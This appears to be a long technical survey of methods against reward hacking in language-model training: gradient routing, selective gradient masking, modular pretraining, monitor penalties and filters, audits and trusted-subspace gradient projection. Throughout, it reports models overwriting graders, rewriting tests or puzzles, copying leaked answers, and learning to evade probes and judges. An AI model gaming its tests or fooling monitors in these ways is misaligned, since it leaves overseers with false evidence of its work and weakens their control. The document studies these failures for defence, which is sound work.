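The same work contains the first test of routing in reinforcement learning, on a network that had 273,000 parameters according to Ward and colleagues. An agent moves around a 5 by 5 grid with a diamond and a ghost in random places. An episode ends when the agent reaches either one, or after 32 steps. The developer wants the agent to go to the diamond and avoid the ghost, but can often see only that it reached one of them.

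At the start of an episode, the environment independently places each of the two squares under oversight with probability $p$. The developer learns which square the agent ended on only if that square is overseen. The agent can see which squares are overseen, so a reward that punishes overseen ghosts teaches it to avoid the ghost only when the ghost is overseen. Cloud and colleagues argue that no reward the developer could compute would specify the right behaviour.

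So they rewarded the agent for reaching either square and tried to separate the two habits inside the network. The policy has a diamond expert $E_D$, a ghost expert $E_G$, and a gate $\Gamma$ that outputs a number between 0 and 1. For a state $s$, the network mixes the experts as

$$\Gamma(s)\,E_D(s) + (1-\Gamma(s))\,E_G(s)$$

and passes the result through a final layer to choose a move. They trained it with REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method, as follows:

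- When the agent reaches an overseen diamond, only the diamond expert learns from the episode, and an extra loss trains the gate to favour that expert.
- When it reaches an overseen ghost, only the ghost expert learns, and the gate learns to favour it instead.
- In every other episode, the whole network receives an ordinary update.

(The final layer learns in all three cases.) After 328 million environment steps, they fixed the gate at 1, which ablates the ghost expert.

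The two main baselines each had a single expert and no gate. One trained on every episode, with a reward of −1 for reaching an overseen ghost and +1 for reaching anything else. The other discarded every episode that ended on a square without oversight. The experimenters scored the methods using the true labels, with +1 for a diamond, −1 for a ghost, and a discount for slow routes.

With routing, the agent performed well enough to be useful even at 1% oversight. At 5%, it matched the baselines given six times as much oversight. The baseline trained on all the data learned to go to the ghost whenever the ghost was closer than the diamond and there was no oversight. The filtered baseline failed to learn the right behaviour below 40% oversight, however long it trained.

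Cloud and colleagues also ran an idealised baseline that could see the outcome of every episode but trained on only a random 10% of them. Early on, it needed three to four times as many training steps as routing at 10% oversight to reach the same score. It eventually scored about 0.2 higher than routing, because the routed agent's ablated policy was no longer attracted to ghosts but had never learned to avoid them, so the agent still walked into a ghost on its shortest path to a diamond.

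#### How much the gate contributed

The experimenters repeated the test with the gate fixed at one half, so that both experts always contributed equally. Routing then produced some specialisation early in training, but on average the specialisation faded. A trained gate without routing did not reliably separate the experts either.

This matters because an expert's gradient is proportional to its weight in the mixture. If the gate gives the ghost expert a weight of 0.95 on an unlabelled episode, that expert's output receives 19 times as much gradient as the diamond expert's. The gate therefore acts as a learned router for unlabelled episodes. Designs that keep two adapters active in a language model have no such gate, and resemble the version in which the separation faded.

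#### The objection from early stopping

A later replication with the original code raised doubts about whether the problem needed routing. The true score of the baseline that trains on everything rises, peaks, and then falls as the policy learns to exploit the lack of oversight. The replicators therefore held some of the overseen episodes out of training and kept the version of the policy that scored best on them. At 1% oversight, this meant training on roughly half of the labels and validating on the other half.

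With this change, the simple baseline roughly matched routing across levels of oversight, though the replicators read routing's scores off the published graph by eye. In their own runs at 1% oversight, early stopping did slightly worse than routing, because even the baseline's best point in training was worse than routing's.

The replicators also noted drawbacks of early stopping. It uses up scarce labels, and it works only if the held-out episodes resemble the ones that matter. That resemblance is hard to ensure when a model can tell whether someone is watching, because a policy that behaved perfectly under oversight and badly elsewhere would pass validation. A monitor that cannot recognise some kind of reward hack cannot supply validation examples of it. Finally, stopping early gives up any skill the model would have gained from further training.

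Still, the objection holds for the gridworld. Routing with a trained gate can separate two behaviours there using very few labels, but a much simpler method gets most of the benefit.

### Selective Gradient Masking

By the end of 2025, the strongest evidence for absorption came from pretraining. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version of routing called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). In every layer, they reserved a few MLP neurons and one attention head, a unit that moves information between positions in the text. These were the quarantine parameters, and everything else was shared. The treatment of each example depended on its label:

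| Example | Forward pass | Shared parameters | Quarantine parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | Whole network | No update | Update |
| Labelled as safe | Quarantine set to zero | Update | No update |
| Unlabelled | Whole network | Update | Update |

The safe examples train the shared parameters to work alone, as they will when the developer deploys the model. This should reduce the damage from ablation.

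The other main change is where the mask acts. Cloud and colleagues had masked the gradients of activations, the outputs of neurons. In an MLP that computes $h = \sigma(W_1 x)$ and then $W_2 h$, the gradient for $W_2$ is $\delta h^\top$, where $\delta$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the MLP's output. This does not depend on the gradient at $h$, so masking that gradient protects $W_1, but unwanted examples can still change $W_2$. The mask also stops gradients from passing through those neurons to earlier layers, which distorts the gradients there.

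SGTM instead lets backpropagation run normally and then sets the gradients of the shared parameters to zero. Unwanted examples therefore cannot change the shared part of either matrix, and the quarantine parameters get exactly the gradients they would have had without a mask. In a comparison on Wikipedia text, the older variant ended training at about the point a filtered model had reached after 20% of its training.

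#### Missing labels and leakage

In a controlled test, Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted knowledge. They moved a random share of the Spanish stories into the unlabelled data. At every nonzero rate of missing labels, the SGTM model was worse at Spanish after ablation than a model trained on filtered data, and somewhat worse at English. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, the SGTM model's English was about as good as the filtered model's after 80% of training, and its Spanish was almost as poor as that of a model that had seen none.

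They also measured how much Spanish the shared parameters had learned from the unlabelled stories. They trained ordinary models on all the English data plus varying amounts of Spanish, and recorded each model's loss on Spanish. This let them convert an ablated model's loss into an equivalent number of Spanish tokens. Leakage is that number divided by the number of unlabelled Spanish tokens the model saw.

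When 20% of the Spanish was unlabelled, the model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After ablation, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so leakage was 0.7%. Filtering has 100% leakage by definition. Across models from 8 million to 64 million parameters, larger models leaked less, even though the quarantine stayed the same size and so made up a smaller share of the larger models. The largest model's leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled.

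These figures may be too low. Ablation can leave a model assigning very low probabilities to Spanish words, which makes its loss higher than its knowledge of Spanish warrants. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their other tests by fitting one adjustment per vocabulary item after ablation. They omitted the correction when they measured leakage, to simplify comparisons between sizes.

#### Where unlabelled examples send their gradients

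Absorption would produce low leakage, but low leakage is only indirect evidence of the mechanism. To examine the mechanism, Shilov and colleagues ran new examples without masks through a model trained with complete labels. For each example, they measured the size of the gradient relative to the size of the parameters.

Spanish examples mostly updated the quarantine parameters, and English examples mostly updated the shared ones. The quarantine parameters also received much larger gradients from Spanish than from English. But the shared parameters received only slightly larger gradients from English than from Spanish, so by this measure Spanish was still changing them nearly as much as English was.

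That is hard to reconcile with leakage of about 1%, unless the gradients from Spanish data to the shared parameters do little to improve the model's Spanish once the quarantine is removed. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the gradients matters as well as their size, and leave the question to future work. They also divided by parameter size, and the quarantine held only 64 of the 2,048 MLP neurons in each layer, so a large relative change there could be smaller in absolute terms than a modest relative change to the rest. Ward and colleagues later failed to find a comparably strong separation in reinforcement learning.

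#### Biology on Wikipedia, and the cost

A second experiment used labels from a real classifier. Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which accounted for 3.7% of the text. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which deleted the biology articles, and a strict one, which also deleted medicine, chemistry and earth science. After ablation, the SGTM model had a higher loss on biology than either filtered model. On the neighbouring subjects, its loss was between theirs.

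To express the cost, they estimated how much computation an ordinary model would have needed to reach the same loss:

| Subject | Weak filter | Strict filter | SGTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95–96% less | 95–96% less | 99% less |
| Medicine, chemistry, earth science | 7% less | 67% less | 38% less |
| General knowledge | 10% more | 15% more | 5–6% less |

SGTM wasted about 6% of its training computation, as measured by general knowledge. (The figure is 5% in some places and 6% in others.) The filtered models did better than an ordinary model on this measure because they trained on other subjects in place of biology.

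Even before ablation, with the quarantine still active, the model performed as poorly on biology as if it had trained with 85% less computation, because the small quarantine could not learn biology well by itself. A larger quarantine with looser masks reduced that figure to 30%, but ablation then removed less of the knowledge. Poor performance before ablation may not matter to a developer who intends to delete the knowledge anyway.

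#### Relearning

A high loss after ablation could also mean that the knowledge is still in the shared parameters but disconnected. To test this, Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned all the parameters of each model on an equal mixture of biology and other text, and counted how many biology tokens each needed to match a model trained on everything. They also tested RMU, a popular method that scrambles a finished model's internal representations of an unwanted topic.

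| Method | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |

The filtered models are the right comparison because they were trained without most of the biology data. By this test, the shared parameters retained little more biology knowledge than the filtered models did, while RMU had mostly hidden the knowledge rather than removing it.

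SGTM may have had a slight advantage in this comparison because its model started slightly worse on general knowledge than either filtered model. Shilov and colleagues repeated the test with earlier versions of the filtered models, chosen to match the SGTM model on general knowledge. The SGTM model then took about as long to recover as the model with the weak filter, but its biology loss fell faster at first, which suggests that ablation had removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

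### Modular pretraining in 2026

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended routing to several topics at once. Its method, GRAM, gives a model a large core and four small modules, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A developer could switch on the virology module for a vaccine laboratory and leave it off for everyone else.

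GRAM's masks are looser than SGTM's. Training on a labelled virology text always updates the virology module, and in the main experiment it also had a 50% chance of updating the core. On some general text, the training code activates a random module so the core learns to work with or without a module.

Roland and colleagues score each model by its compute ratio, the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss. A ratio of 1 on virology means the model is as good at virology as one trained normally on everything. With complete labels, GRAM and a simpler approach without routing both closely matched filtering. The simpler approach trains a core without the four topics, freezes it, and then trains a LoRA adapter on each topic. Routing therefore has little advantage for removal when a developer can label everything.

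The methods separated when only half of the training data had labels. On unlabelled text, GRAM activated and updated the core and every module, while the other methods treated it as general text. The average ratio on the topics meant for removal was 0.60 with GRAM, and 0.85 with both filtering and the LoRA approach. (A ratio of 0.60 is less alarming than it sounds, because much of what helps a small model predict virology papers is general English.)

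Relearning gave similar results to those on Wikipedia. In a test on children's stories, a short round of fine-tuning raised the ratio on removed topics from 0.77 to 0.86 with GRAM and from 0.78 to 0.87 with filtering. With a method meant to erase the topics after training, the ratio rose from 0.84 to 0.98, which is almost complete recovery.

Roland and colleagues also trained models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size. Because those runs used complete labels, they show that ablation still works in larger models but provide little evidence about whether absorption does. Roland and colleagues did not look for absorption directly. They offer it as the likely reason for the result with missing labels, but list it among the things they have not established.

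### Why hacks may be harder to absorb

All of these language-model results concern knowledge learned in pretraining. The models started from random parameters, so they could first learn Spanish or virology in the quarantine. A model that starts reinforcement learning already knows how to write a test function, and that knowledge is in frozen weights that ablation won't change. Early attempts to use Expand, Route, Ablate as a fine-tuning method for unlearning failed. Roland and colleagues say they don't know whether later training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, would reinforce or erode their separation.

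A developer also wants to remove something different here. Cloud and colleagues distinguish a capability, such as finding the shortest path to a ghost, from a disposition, the tendency to take that path. Reward hacking in the coding puzzle is mostly a disposition, since the model needs the same Python skills for either answer. Cloud and colleagues speculate that dispositions are easier to localise, but they foresee a problem after ablation. If the quarantine parameters have always handled some kind of situation, the model may never have learned to handle it with the shared parameters alone. Further training could fix that, but it could also bring the disposition back.

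The experimenters also hid labels at random in the story, Spanish and modular-pretraining tests, which favoured routing because every unlabelled example had labelled ones much like it. The Wikipedia labels had natural gaps, such as passages on biology in articles about other subjects, but nobody knows exactly what those labels missed. The tests with "California" and the virology words did use narrow labels, and routing still affected related words.

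Ward and colleagues point out that a monitor for reward hacks is more likely to have systematic blind spots. It might catch every test that always returns "true" but miss every test that leaves out one constraint. In the toy model of absorption, the quarantine took 64 times as much of each update as the shared parameters did, because labelled examples had already built the right feature there. If the undetected hack relies on a different feature, for which both pairs of numbers are still 0.1, half of every update goes to the shared parameters.

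## Late 2025 to early 2026: small test environments for reward hacking

Testing whether routing works despite a monitor's blind spots requires an environment where a language model learns to cheat during reinforcement learning, a perfect check to count the cheating, and runs that use little enough compute to repeat. Two public environments met these requirements for models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, and later work on split parameters uses both. They also let researchers measure how well two simpler remedies work, penalising the rollouts that a monitor flags or leaving them out of the update.

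### A grader that the model can overwrite

In *Steering RL Training*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) gave Qwen3-4B medium and hard LeetCode programming problems. The prompt contains the problem, some worked examples, the first lines of a Python class to complete, and the name of the grading function, `run_tests()`. The training program loads the model's code and then calls that function. If the model's code defines its own `run_tests()`, that definition replaces the real one. The prompt does not mention this loophole.

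A rollout earns 3.0 for passing the tests and 0.5 for correctly formatted code. An honest solution passes the real tests and does not define `run_tests()`. A rollout counts as a hack if it passes the model's own tests but fails the real ones. Some rollouts fit neither definition, such as a correct solution that also overwrites the tests.

Before training, the model tried to overwrite the tests in 0.09% of its answers. Under plain GRPO, hacks outnumbered correct answers after about 80 to 100 steps in every run. After 200 steps, 79% of answers to new problems were hacks, and another 14% were correct but also overwrote the tests. Some replacement functions contained only a `return`, while others printed results without checking them or used the solution's own wrong outputs as the expected answers.

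Confusion about the function's purpose may explain part of this. In a single run whose prompt explained that `run_tests()` checks test cases and raises an error when one fails, the final hack rate was only about 21%.

### Countdown-Code

In *Countdown-Code* (2026), Khalifa, Khan and colleagues introduced the environment behind the earlier puzzle with the numbers 44, 19 and 35. The prompt states that the model gets a reward only if the test passes, and the model reasons before it returns the two files. A rollout is a hack if the returned solution passes the returned test but does not solve the original puzzle. Ward and colleagues distinguish three kinds:

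- **Trivial test substitution:** the model replaces the test with one that always passes.
- **Constraint removal:** the model deletes the check that the expression uses each number exactly once. The bare number 98 then passes.
- **Problem substitution:** the model leaves the test alone and changes the puzzle, for example by setting the target to 60 and answering 44 + 35 − 19.

Models learn to hack less readily here than in the LeetCode environment. Under plain GRPO, only two of eight did. Khalifa and colleagues then added a step before reinforcement learning, fine-tuning the models on 15,599 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed its own test, including the roughly 1.2% in which o4-mini had cheated unprompted. After this fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B began to hack within 100 steps of GRPO, and their hack rates peaked at 80% to 90% during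 training. Llama-3.1-8B's hack rate stayed near zero.

The kind of hack also depended on how a model had been trained. The prepared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rewrote the test in nearly all its hacks, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained without the o4-mini solutions, always changed the target. A monitor that checked only for changes to the test file would have caught nearly all of the 7B model's hacks and none of the 3B model's.

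### Penalties and filters in short runs

*Steering RL Training* compared two ways of using a monitor, a penalty and a filter. The penalty subtracts 3.0 from a flagged rollout's reward, which cancels the reward for passing. The filter, which Wong, Engels and Nanda call screening, drops flagged rollouts from the update. They tested each method with several monitors and did three training runs per combination.

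With perfect labels, the hacking rate was about 0% with the penalty and 0.9% with the filter. Both resulting models also solved more problems than a model trained without the loophole. Imperfect monitors often worked too. A probe (a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input) was only 80% accurate during training, yet the model didn't learn to hack in any run with the probe penalty, but it did in one of the three runs with the probe filter.

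As a judge, Claude Haiku 4.5 was only about 50% accurate during training, but it caught 85% to 95% of the hacks. Penalties based on its judgments gave some protection, but the model learned to hack in two of the three runs that used its judgments as a filter. Across all monitors, the hack rate rose above 20% in four runs with a filter and one with a penalty. At equal monitor accuracy, the filter reduced programming skill by about 2.3 percentage points less than the penalty did.

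Filters can fail because they shrink the batch. In one run, the probe filter removed more than half of the rollouts. Correct answers were rare, so the few hacks that got past the filter dominated the remaining rollouts.

In Countdown-Code, a near-perfect monitor is easy to build because every hack requires the model to change the given numbers, the target or the test. A program can detect this by comparing the returned files with the originals, without knowing the answer. When Khalifa and colleagues subtracted between 0.25 and 0.75 from the reward of 1 that a hack earned, the hack rate of the prepared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct stayed below 20% and its true success rate kept improving. Deleting o4-mini's cheating solutions before fine-tuning was simpler and worked better. Hacking stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles.

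These results make a good case for penalties and filters when the monitor is accurate. Neither requires extra parameters, and the developer deploys the same model that was active during training, so no ablation can damage its skills.

### Why training favours what the monitor misses

Write $M(y) = 1$ if the monitor flags answer $y$ and 0 otherwise. With a penalty $P$, the model no longer trains on the original reward $r(y)$ but on

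$$r'(y) = r(y) - P\,M(y).$$

The monitor is now part of the reward. An answer gets the maximum reward if it passes the tests and the monitor doesn't flag it, so an undetected hack gets the same reward as an honest solution.

Consider a group with one honest success, one flagged hack, one missed hack and one honest failure. Passing earns 1, failing earns 0, and the penalty is 1. The advantages are:

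| Rollout | No intervention | Penalty | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest success | +0.58 | +1.00 | +0.71 |
| Flagged hack | +0.58 | −1.00 | Removed |
| Missed hack | +0.58 | +1.00 | +0.71 |
| Honest failure | −1.73 | −1.00 | −1.41 |

Both remedies reinforce the missed hack more strongly, because the detected hack no longer counts as a success in the same group. The honest success gets the same boost, but honest attempts often fail, while an undetected hack can work every time. Basic gradient routing keeps the advantages in the "no intervention" column, so it adds no incentive to switch from detectable hacks to undetectable ones, although the missed hack still updates the shared parameters.

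A larger penalty solves the problem only if the monitor's errors are random. Suppose passing earns $a$, failing earns $b$, and the monitor catches a given kind of hack with probability $q$. The average reward for that hack is $a - qP$, which is below the reward for failing only if

$$P > \frac{a-b}{q}.$$

In the LeetCode environment, $a = 3.5$ and $b = 0.5$, so a monitor that catches 90% of hacks needs a penalty above 3.33. *Steering RL Training* reports a run with such a monitor and a penalty of 3.0, in which hacking still emerged. The average hack earned $3.5 - 0.9 \times 3.0 = 0.8$, more than the 0.5 for an honest failure. A penalty of 4.0 would have lowered the average to −0.1, but it would also have punished false alarms more severely.

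If the monitor never catches a certain kind of hack, $q$ is zero for that kind and no penalty is large enough to deter it. Training then tends to move towards the kinds with the lowest $q$. For example, when Ward and colleagues penalised only trivial test substitution, the model learned constraint removal instead.

The model can also disguise a hack that the monitor used to catch. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) warns that penalising a model for revealing its intent to hack in its written reasoning can teach it to hide that intent and keep hacking.

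### Longer runs with less informed monitors

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), a later paper from the LeetCode environment's creators, repeated their experiments with ten runs per condition and 400 steps instead of 200. The results were less encouraging, as the model still learned to hack in most runs with a standard probe or judge penalty.

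The new probe was at a disadvantage because it was trained on unrelated examples of deception, while the earlier probe was trained on examples of the same loophole. The new probe caught only 51% of hacks in a test before reinforcement learning began. The judge, Qwen3 235B, was not given a description of the loophole. It classified 86% of answers correctly before then, but its accuracy dropped sharply as the model adapted. Three other judges that were not used in training also became much less accurate on the same answers.

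Under the judge penalty, hacks came with more reassuring text. The share of hacks with an explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%, and the share that printed labelled test cases rose from 5% to 21%. Each feature correlated only very weakly with the judge's accuracy on hacks (about −0.03), so neither alone explains much of the evasion.

The best evidence that a monitor's blind spots matter more than its overall accuracy comes from artificial monitors. Wong and colleagues made these by randomly flipping some perfect labels, which left no pattern for the model to exploit. At 70% and 90% accuracy, the artificial monitors did as well as or better than real monitors that were at least as accurate before training.

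A penalty can also make a probe less reliable without any visible sign. In one run, a very sensitive probe produced many false alarms. The model never learned to hack, but its activations still shifted in a way that avoided the penalty. The probe's detection rate on a stored set of hacks fell from 89% to 48%, so it would have missed many hacks if they had appeared later.

#### A perfect filter that failed

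Reward hacking emerged in four of ten runs even when a filter with perfect labels removed every labeled hack. An answer was labeled a hack only if it overwrote the tests and was also wrong. Correct answers that overwrote the tests stayed in the batch and received full reward, so the model kept learning to overwrite the tests.

Routing would have the same problem. If a mask diverts only the wrong answers, the shared parameters can still learn to overwrite tests from correct answers that do so. A developer therefore has to decide whether the monitor should flag the harmful result or the behaviour that leads to it. Wong and colleagues recommend a sensitive monitor, which also removes many of the attempts to overwrite tests.

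Better design helped in other environments. In one, Qwen3-4B wrote short biographies and learned to invent facts because the reward gave too much weight to detail. The standard judge penalty had no effect, but a stronger judge with a lower threshold, combined with easier training examples, reduced the hack rate by 86 percentage points. Easier problems also helped without any monitor. In the LeetCode environment, the model learned to hack in 60% of runs on an easy set, compared with all runs on the usual set.

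### Using a limited number of accurate checks

Sometimes a developer has an accurate check that takes too many resources to run on every rollout. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how to allocate a limited number of such checks. They tested their approach in both environments, starting from models that already hacked in about a quarter of rollouts.

One design choice is what reward to give a caught hack. Suppose a LeetCode group contains two hacks with rewards of 3.5 and two honest failures with rewards of 0.5. If an audit catches both hacks and lowers their rewards to 0.5, all four rewards are equal and every advantage is zero, so the group neither reinforces nor discourages hacking. Li, Wang and colleagues instead give a caught hack $2b - a$, where $a$ is the hack's original reward and $b$ is the reward for an honest failure. In this example, that lowers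 each hack's reward by 6.0 instead of 3.0, to −2.5, which exactly reverses the group's original advantages.

The size of the penalty made a large difference even when they audited every rollout that passed the tests. Three runs with the smaller penalty had hack rates of 21%, 1% and 8% in the last ten of 40 steps, while hacking disappeared with the larger one. The smaller penalty had been enough in *Steering RL Training*, where the model rarely hacked at the start, so preventing a hack may take a smaller penalty than removing an established one.

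The other choice is which rollouts to audit. In a group of 16 rollouts, a hack gets an advantage of 3.75 if it is the only rollout to pass and 0.56 if it is one of 12 that pass. Li, Wang and colleagues therefore first audit the groups with the fewest passes.

In the LeetCode environment, auditing up to a third of the passing rollouts at each step in this order reduced hacking to nearly zero within about ten steps in all three runs. Auditing groups in random order, with the same penalty and fraction, left hack rates of 36% to 52%, compared with 53% without audits. Random order also used almost twice as many checks, because hacking kept the number of passing rollouts high. Auditing only a fifth of the passing rollouts worked in both runs at that setting, but auditing a tenth failed in both.

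A well-designed penalty can therefore remove hacking without splitting the model's parameters when a reliable check exists. But these runs lasted only 40 steps and used the environment's own check, which was perfect. Li, Wang and colleagues expect that an imperfect check would push the model towards hacks that the check misses, as would any other imperfect monitor used in the reward.

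## May 2026: projecting updates onto a trusted subspace

Penalties, filters and audits all depend on recognising hacks. A preliminary workshop study from May 2026 proposed trusted-direction gradient alignment, a method that needs no examples of hacks. The developer first trains the model briefly on clean data and records the main directions in which its weights move. The developer then restricts weight updates during reinforcement learning to those directions.

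### How the projection works

The procedure has four steps:

1. Fine-tune the model for a short time, by ordinary supervised learning, on data without the loophole.
2. For each weight matrix, compute the change $\Delta W$ that this training caused, and use singular value decomposition to write it as a sum $\sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$. Each $u_i$ is a direction in the layer's output, each $v_i$ is a direction in its input, and the singular value $\sigma_i$ is the size of the term.
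3. Put the $K$ output directions with the largest singular values into the columns of a matrix $U$. Give each direction a weight proportional to its singular value, and put the weights on the diagonal of a matrix $\Lambda$.
4. During reinforcement learning, replace each matrix's gradient $G$ with

$$G' = U \Lambda U^\top G .$$

Here $U^\top G$ is the part of the gradient that lies along each trusted output direction, $\Lambda$ rescales those parts, and $U$ maps them back to the full matrix.

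Suppose a layer has three inputs and three outputs. The first two inputs respond to the text of a maths question. The third responds to a correct answer that has leaked into the prompt. Let the clean weight change and a later gradient from reinforcement learning be

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix}3&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad G = \begin{pmatrix}2&0&1\\0&2&0\\0&0&4\end{pmatrix}.$$

The third column of $\Delta W$ is zero because the clean data contains no leaked answers. The singular values are 3 and 1, and the trusted directions are the first two outputs. With $K=2$ and weights that add up to one, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, so

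$$G' = \begin{pmatrix}1.5&0&0.75\\0&0.5&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The projection removes the largest entry, the 4 that connected the leaked answer to an output that clean training never changed. The 0.75 in the top row remains, so the model can still learn to use the leaked answer, but only through an output direction that honest work also uses. With $K=1$, the top row would be $(2, 0, 1)$ and the other rows would be zero, which has the same problem. The method restricts which outputs a layer can learn to write, but not which inputs can trigger them.

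### Directional drift

The idea builds on a finding by Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*. They took models trained with reinforcement learning and kept only the largest singular component of each weight change, rescaled to the size of the whole change. On average, this recovered about 99% of the trained models' reasoning performance. The direction of that component also changed almost linearly over training.

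If honest learning follows a steady direction, a change of direction might be a sign of hacking. The workshop study measured the similarity between the dominant update directions at steps 20 and 80, where 1 means identical. It was about 0.8 in clean runs and about 0.6 in hacking runs. If these numbers are cosines, the direction turned by about 37 degrees in clean runs and 53 degrees in hacking runs. The gap remained when the researchers compared the top five directions instead of one.

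The drift may not be specific to hacking. A model that first gets better at maths and then learns to copy leaked answers has learned two things in sequence, and its updates would probably change direction even if both were legitimate skills.

The source of the trusted directions is another weak point. Cai and colleagues looked for the same two properties in models trained by supervised fine-tuning and by distillation, and found neither. Those updates were also one to two orders of magnitude larger, and recovering their benefits took many more directions. The trusted directions come from supervised training, so the top few may leave out much of what reinforcement learning needs. (A very short supervised run might behave better than the full ones that they examined.)

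Better evidence supports the broader premise that hacks and honest answers push the parameters in different directions. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) computed a gradient for each response, compressed it with a random projection, and sorted the results into two clusters. A language model then inspected the 16 responses nearest each cluster's centre to label it. On code and logic problems, this method identified hacks with an F1 score of around 80%, well above a monitor that read the model's written reasoning. But they computed the gradients only for small LoRA adapters in five of the model's layers. These gradients depend on a layer's inputs as well as its outputs, so the difference between clusters could lie mostly on the input side, which the trusted projection doesn't restrict.

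### The test on leaked answers

The workshop study trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths problems with a loophole taken from *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025). The correct answer appears just before the question, where it looks like a problem number. The model is supposed to work out the answer, but it gets full reward if it copies the number and writes plausible reasoning around it. One such model got the wrong result because of a mistake in its working, then "corrected" itself to match the leaked answer.

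The true reward came out as follows:

| Training | True reward |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, at its peak | 0.505 |
| Ordinary, after two epochs | 0.00 |
| Trusted directions, rank 1 | 0.514 |
| Trusted directions, rank 5 | 0.529 |
| Trusted directions, rank 10 | 0.510 |

An epoch is one pass through the training problems. The projection's score is far above ordinary training's final score but at most 0.024 above its peak score. The three ranks are also hard to tell apart. If the scores come from the 1,498 problems that Wang, Joshi and colleagues held out, each has an error of about 0.013 from sampling alone.

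Wang, Pham and colleagues provide a rough ceiling. They trained the same model on the same kind of problems and measured a true accuracy of 48.4% without leaked answers and 5.7% with them. They counted an answer as truly correct only if the model also got it right when given a wrong hint, so their percentages are not directly comparable with the table. Still, scores just above 0.5 suggest that, with the projection, the model can learn most of the maths it would learn without the leak.

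The small gap to the peak suggests that the clean data could be used more simply, for early stopping, which roughly matched routing in the gridworld. Keeping the checkpoint that scores best on held-out clean problems would give about 0.01 to 0.02 less true reward than projection. The fairest baseline is therefore early stopping with the same clean data, rather than ordinary training that continues until the model has collapsed.

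The projection delays hacking but does not prevent it, and higher ranks delay it less. A delay can have ordinary causes in this environment, such as a leak that is harder to use. Wang, Joshi and colleagues replaced the leaked answer with a small calculation, such as 3×3+3 for 12. A 7-billion-parameter model took longer to exploit the leak when the calculation had more steps, but its reward ended near 1 in every version.

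### A LoRA adapter with one half fixed

The projection can be written as a familiar adapter, which makes it easier to see what could cause the delay. Under plain gradient descent with step size $\eta$, each step changes the weights by $-\eta\, U\Lambda U^\top G$. Now take a LoRA adapter $BA$, fix $B = U\Lambda^{1/2}$, start $A$ at zero, and train only $A$. By the chain rule, the gradient for $A$ is $B^\top G$, so one step changes the adapted matrix by

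$$B\,(-\eta\, B^\top G) = -\eta\, U\Lambda^{1/2}\Lambda^{1/2}U^\top G = -\eta\, U\Lambda U^\top G .$$

The two models start out identical and take the same first step, so they have the same gradient at the second step, and so on for the whole run. *On the Duality between Gradient Transformations and Adapters* (Torroba-Hennigen, Lang and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that any fixed linear transformation of the gradient corresponds to training some linear adapter.

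The proof also covers Adam, as long as the optimiser updates the small matrix $A$. If the training code projects the full gradient before passing it to Adam, the equivalence no longer holds, because Adam's entrywise rescaling can move the weights in directions outside the trusted subspace.

So trusted-direction alignment is roughly a LoRA adapter whose output matrix comes from clean training and never changes. At rank 1, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has only 4,096 trainable parameters, compared with 16.8 million if the whole matrix were trained. An adapter that small might learn everything more slowly, whatever its output directions are.

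### Clean directions or slower learning?

If the projection made all learning three times slower, hacking would also appear three times later, and a model scored after two epochs could look protected when it had only learned less. The results for different ranks cannot rule out such a general slowdown. Allowing more directions should speed up all learning, but it should also leave more room for the hack. Higher ranks should therefore delay hacking less whether the projection slows all learning or blocks the hack specifically.

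A control run could separate them by replacing the clean output directions with $K$ random ones, keeping the weights $\Lambda$ and the size of the updates the same. The sizes must match because, in a layer with 4,096 outputs, a gradient's component along a random direction is typically only about 1/64 of the gradient's length, while its component along a clean direction is presumably larger. If random directions delay hacking as much as clean ones and the model learns the maths equally well, the clean data contributes nothing. If the model hacks sooner with random directions, or learns less maths before hacking, the choice of directions matters.

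Random directions can work almost as well as directions computed from the gradients. Torroba-Hennigen and colleagues pretrained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters and got a perplexity of 13.62 with a subspace computed from the gradients, 13.71 with a random one, and 12.44 without a projection (lower is better). They used 512 directions and replaced them every 200 steps, which is far less restrictive than using one to ten fixed directions.

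A study of reinforcement learning from August 2026 shows what such controls look like. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GCPO*, used a projection for a different purpose, to keep training stable. They found the eight largest input and output directions of each pretrained weight matrix and barred updates from using them. They trained GLM4-9B on maths problems with several versions of the constraint:

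| Updates | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| LoRA without a constraint | 72.3% |
| Kept out of the main pretrained directions | 74.6% |
| Random subspace | 66.5% |
| Restricted to the main pretrained directions | 62.6% |

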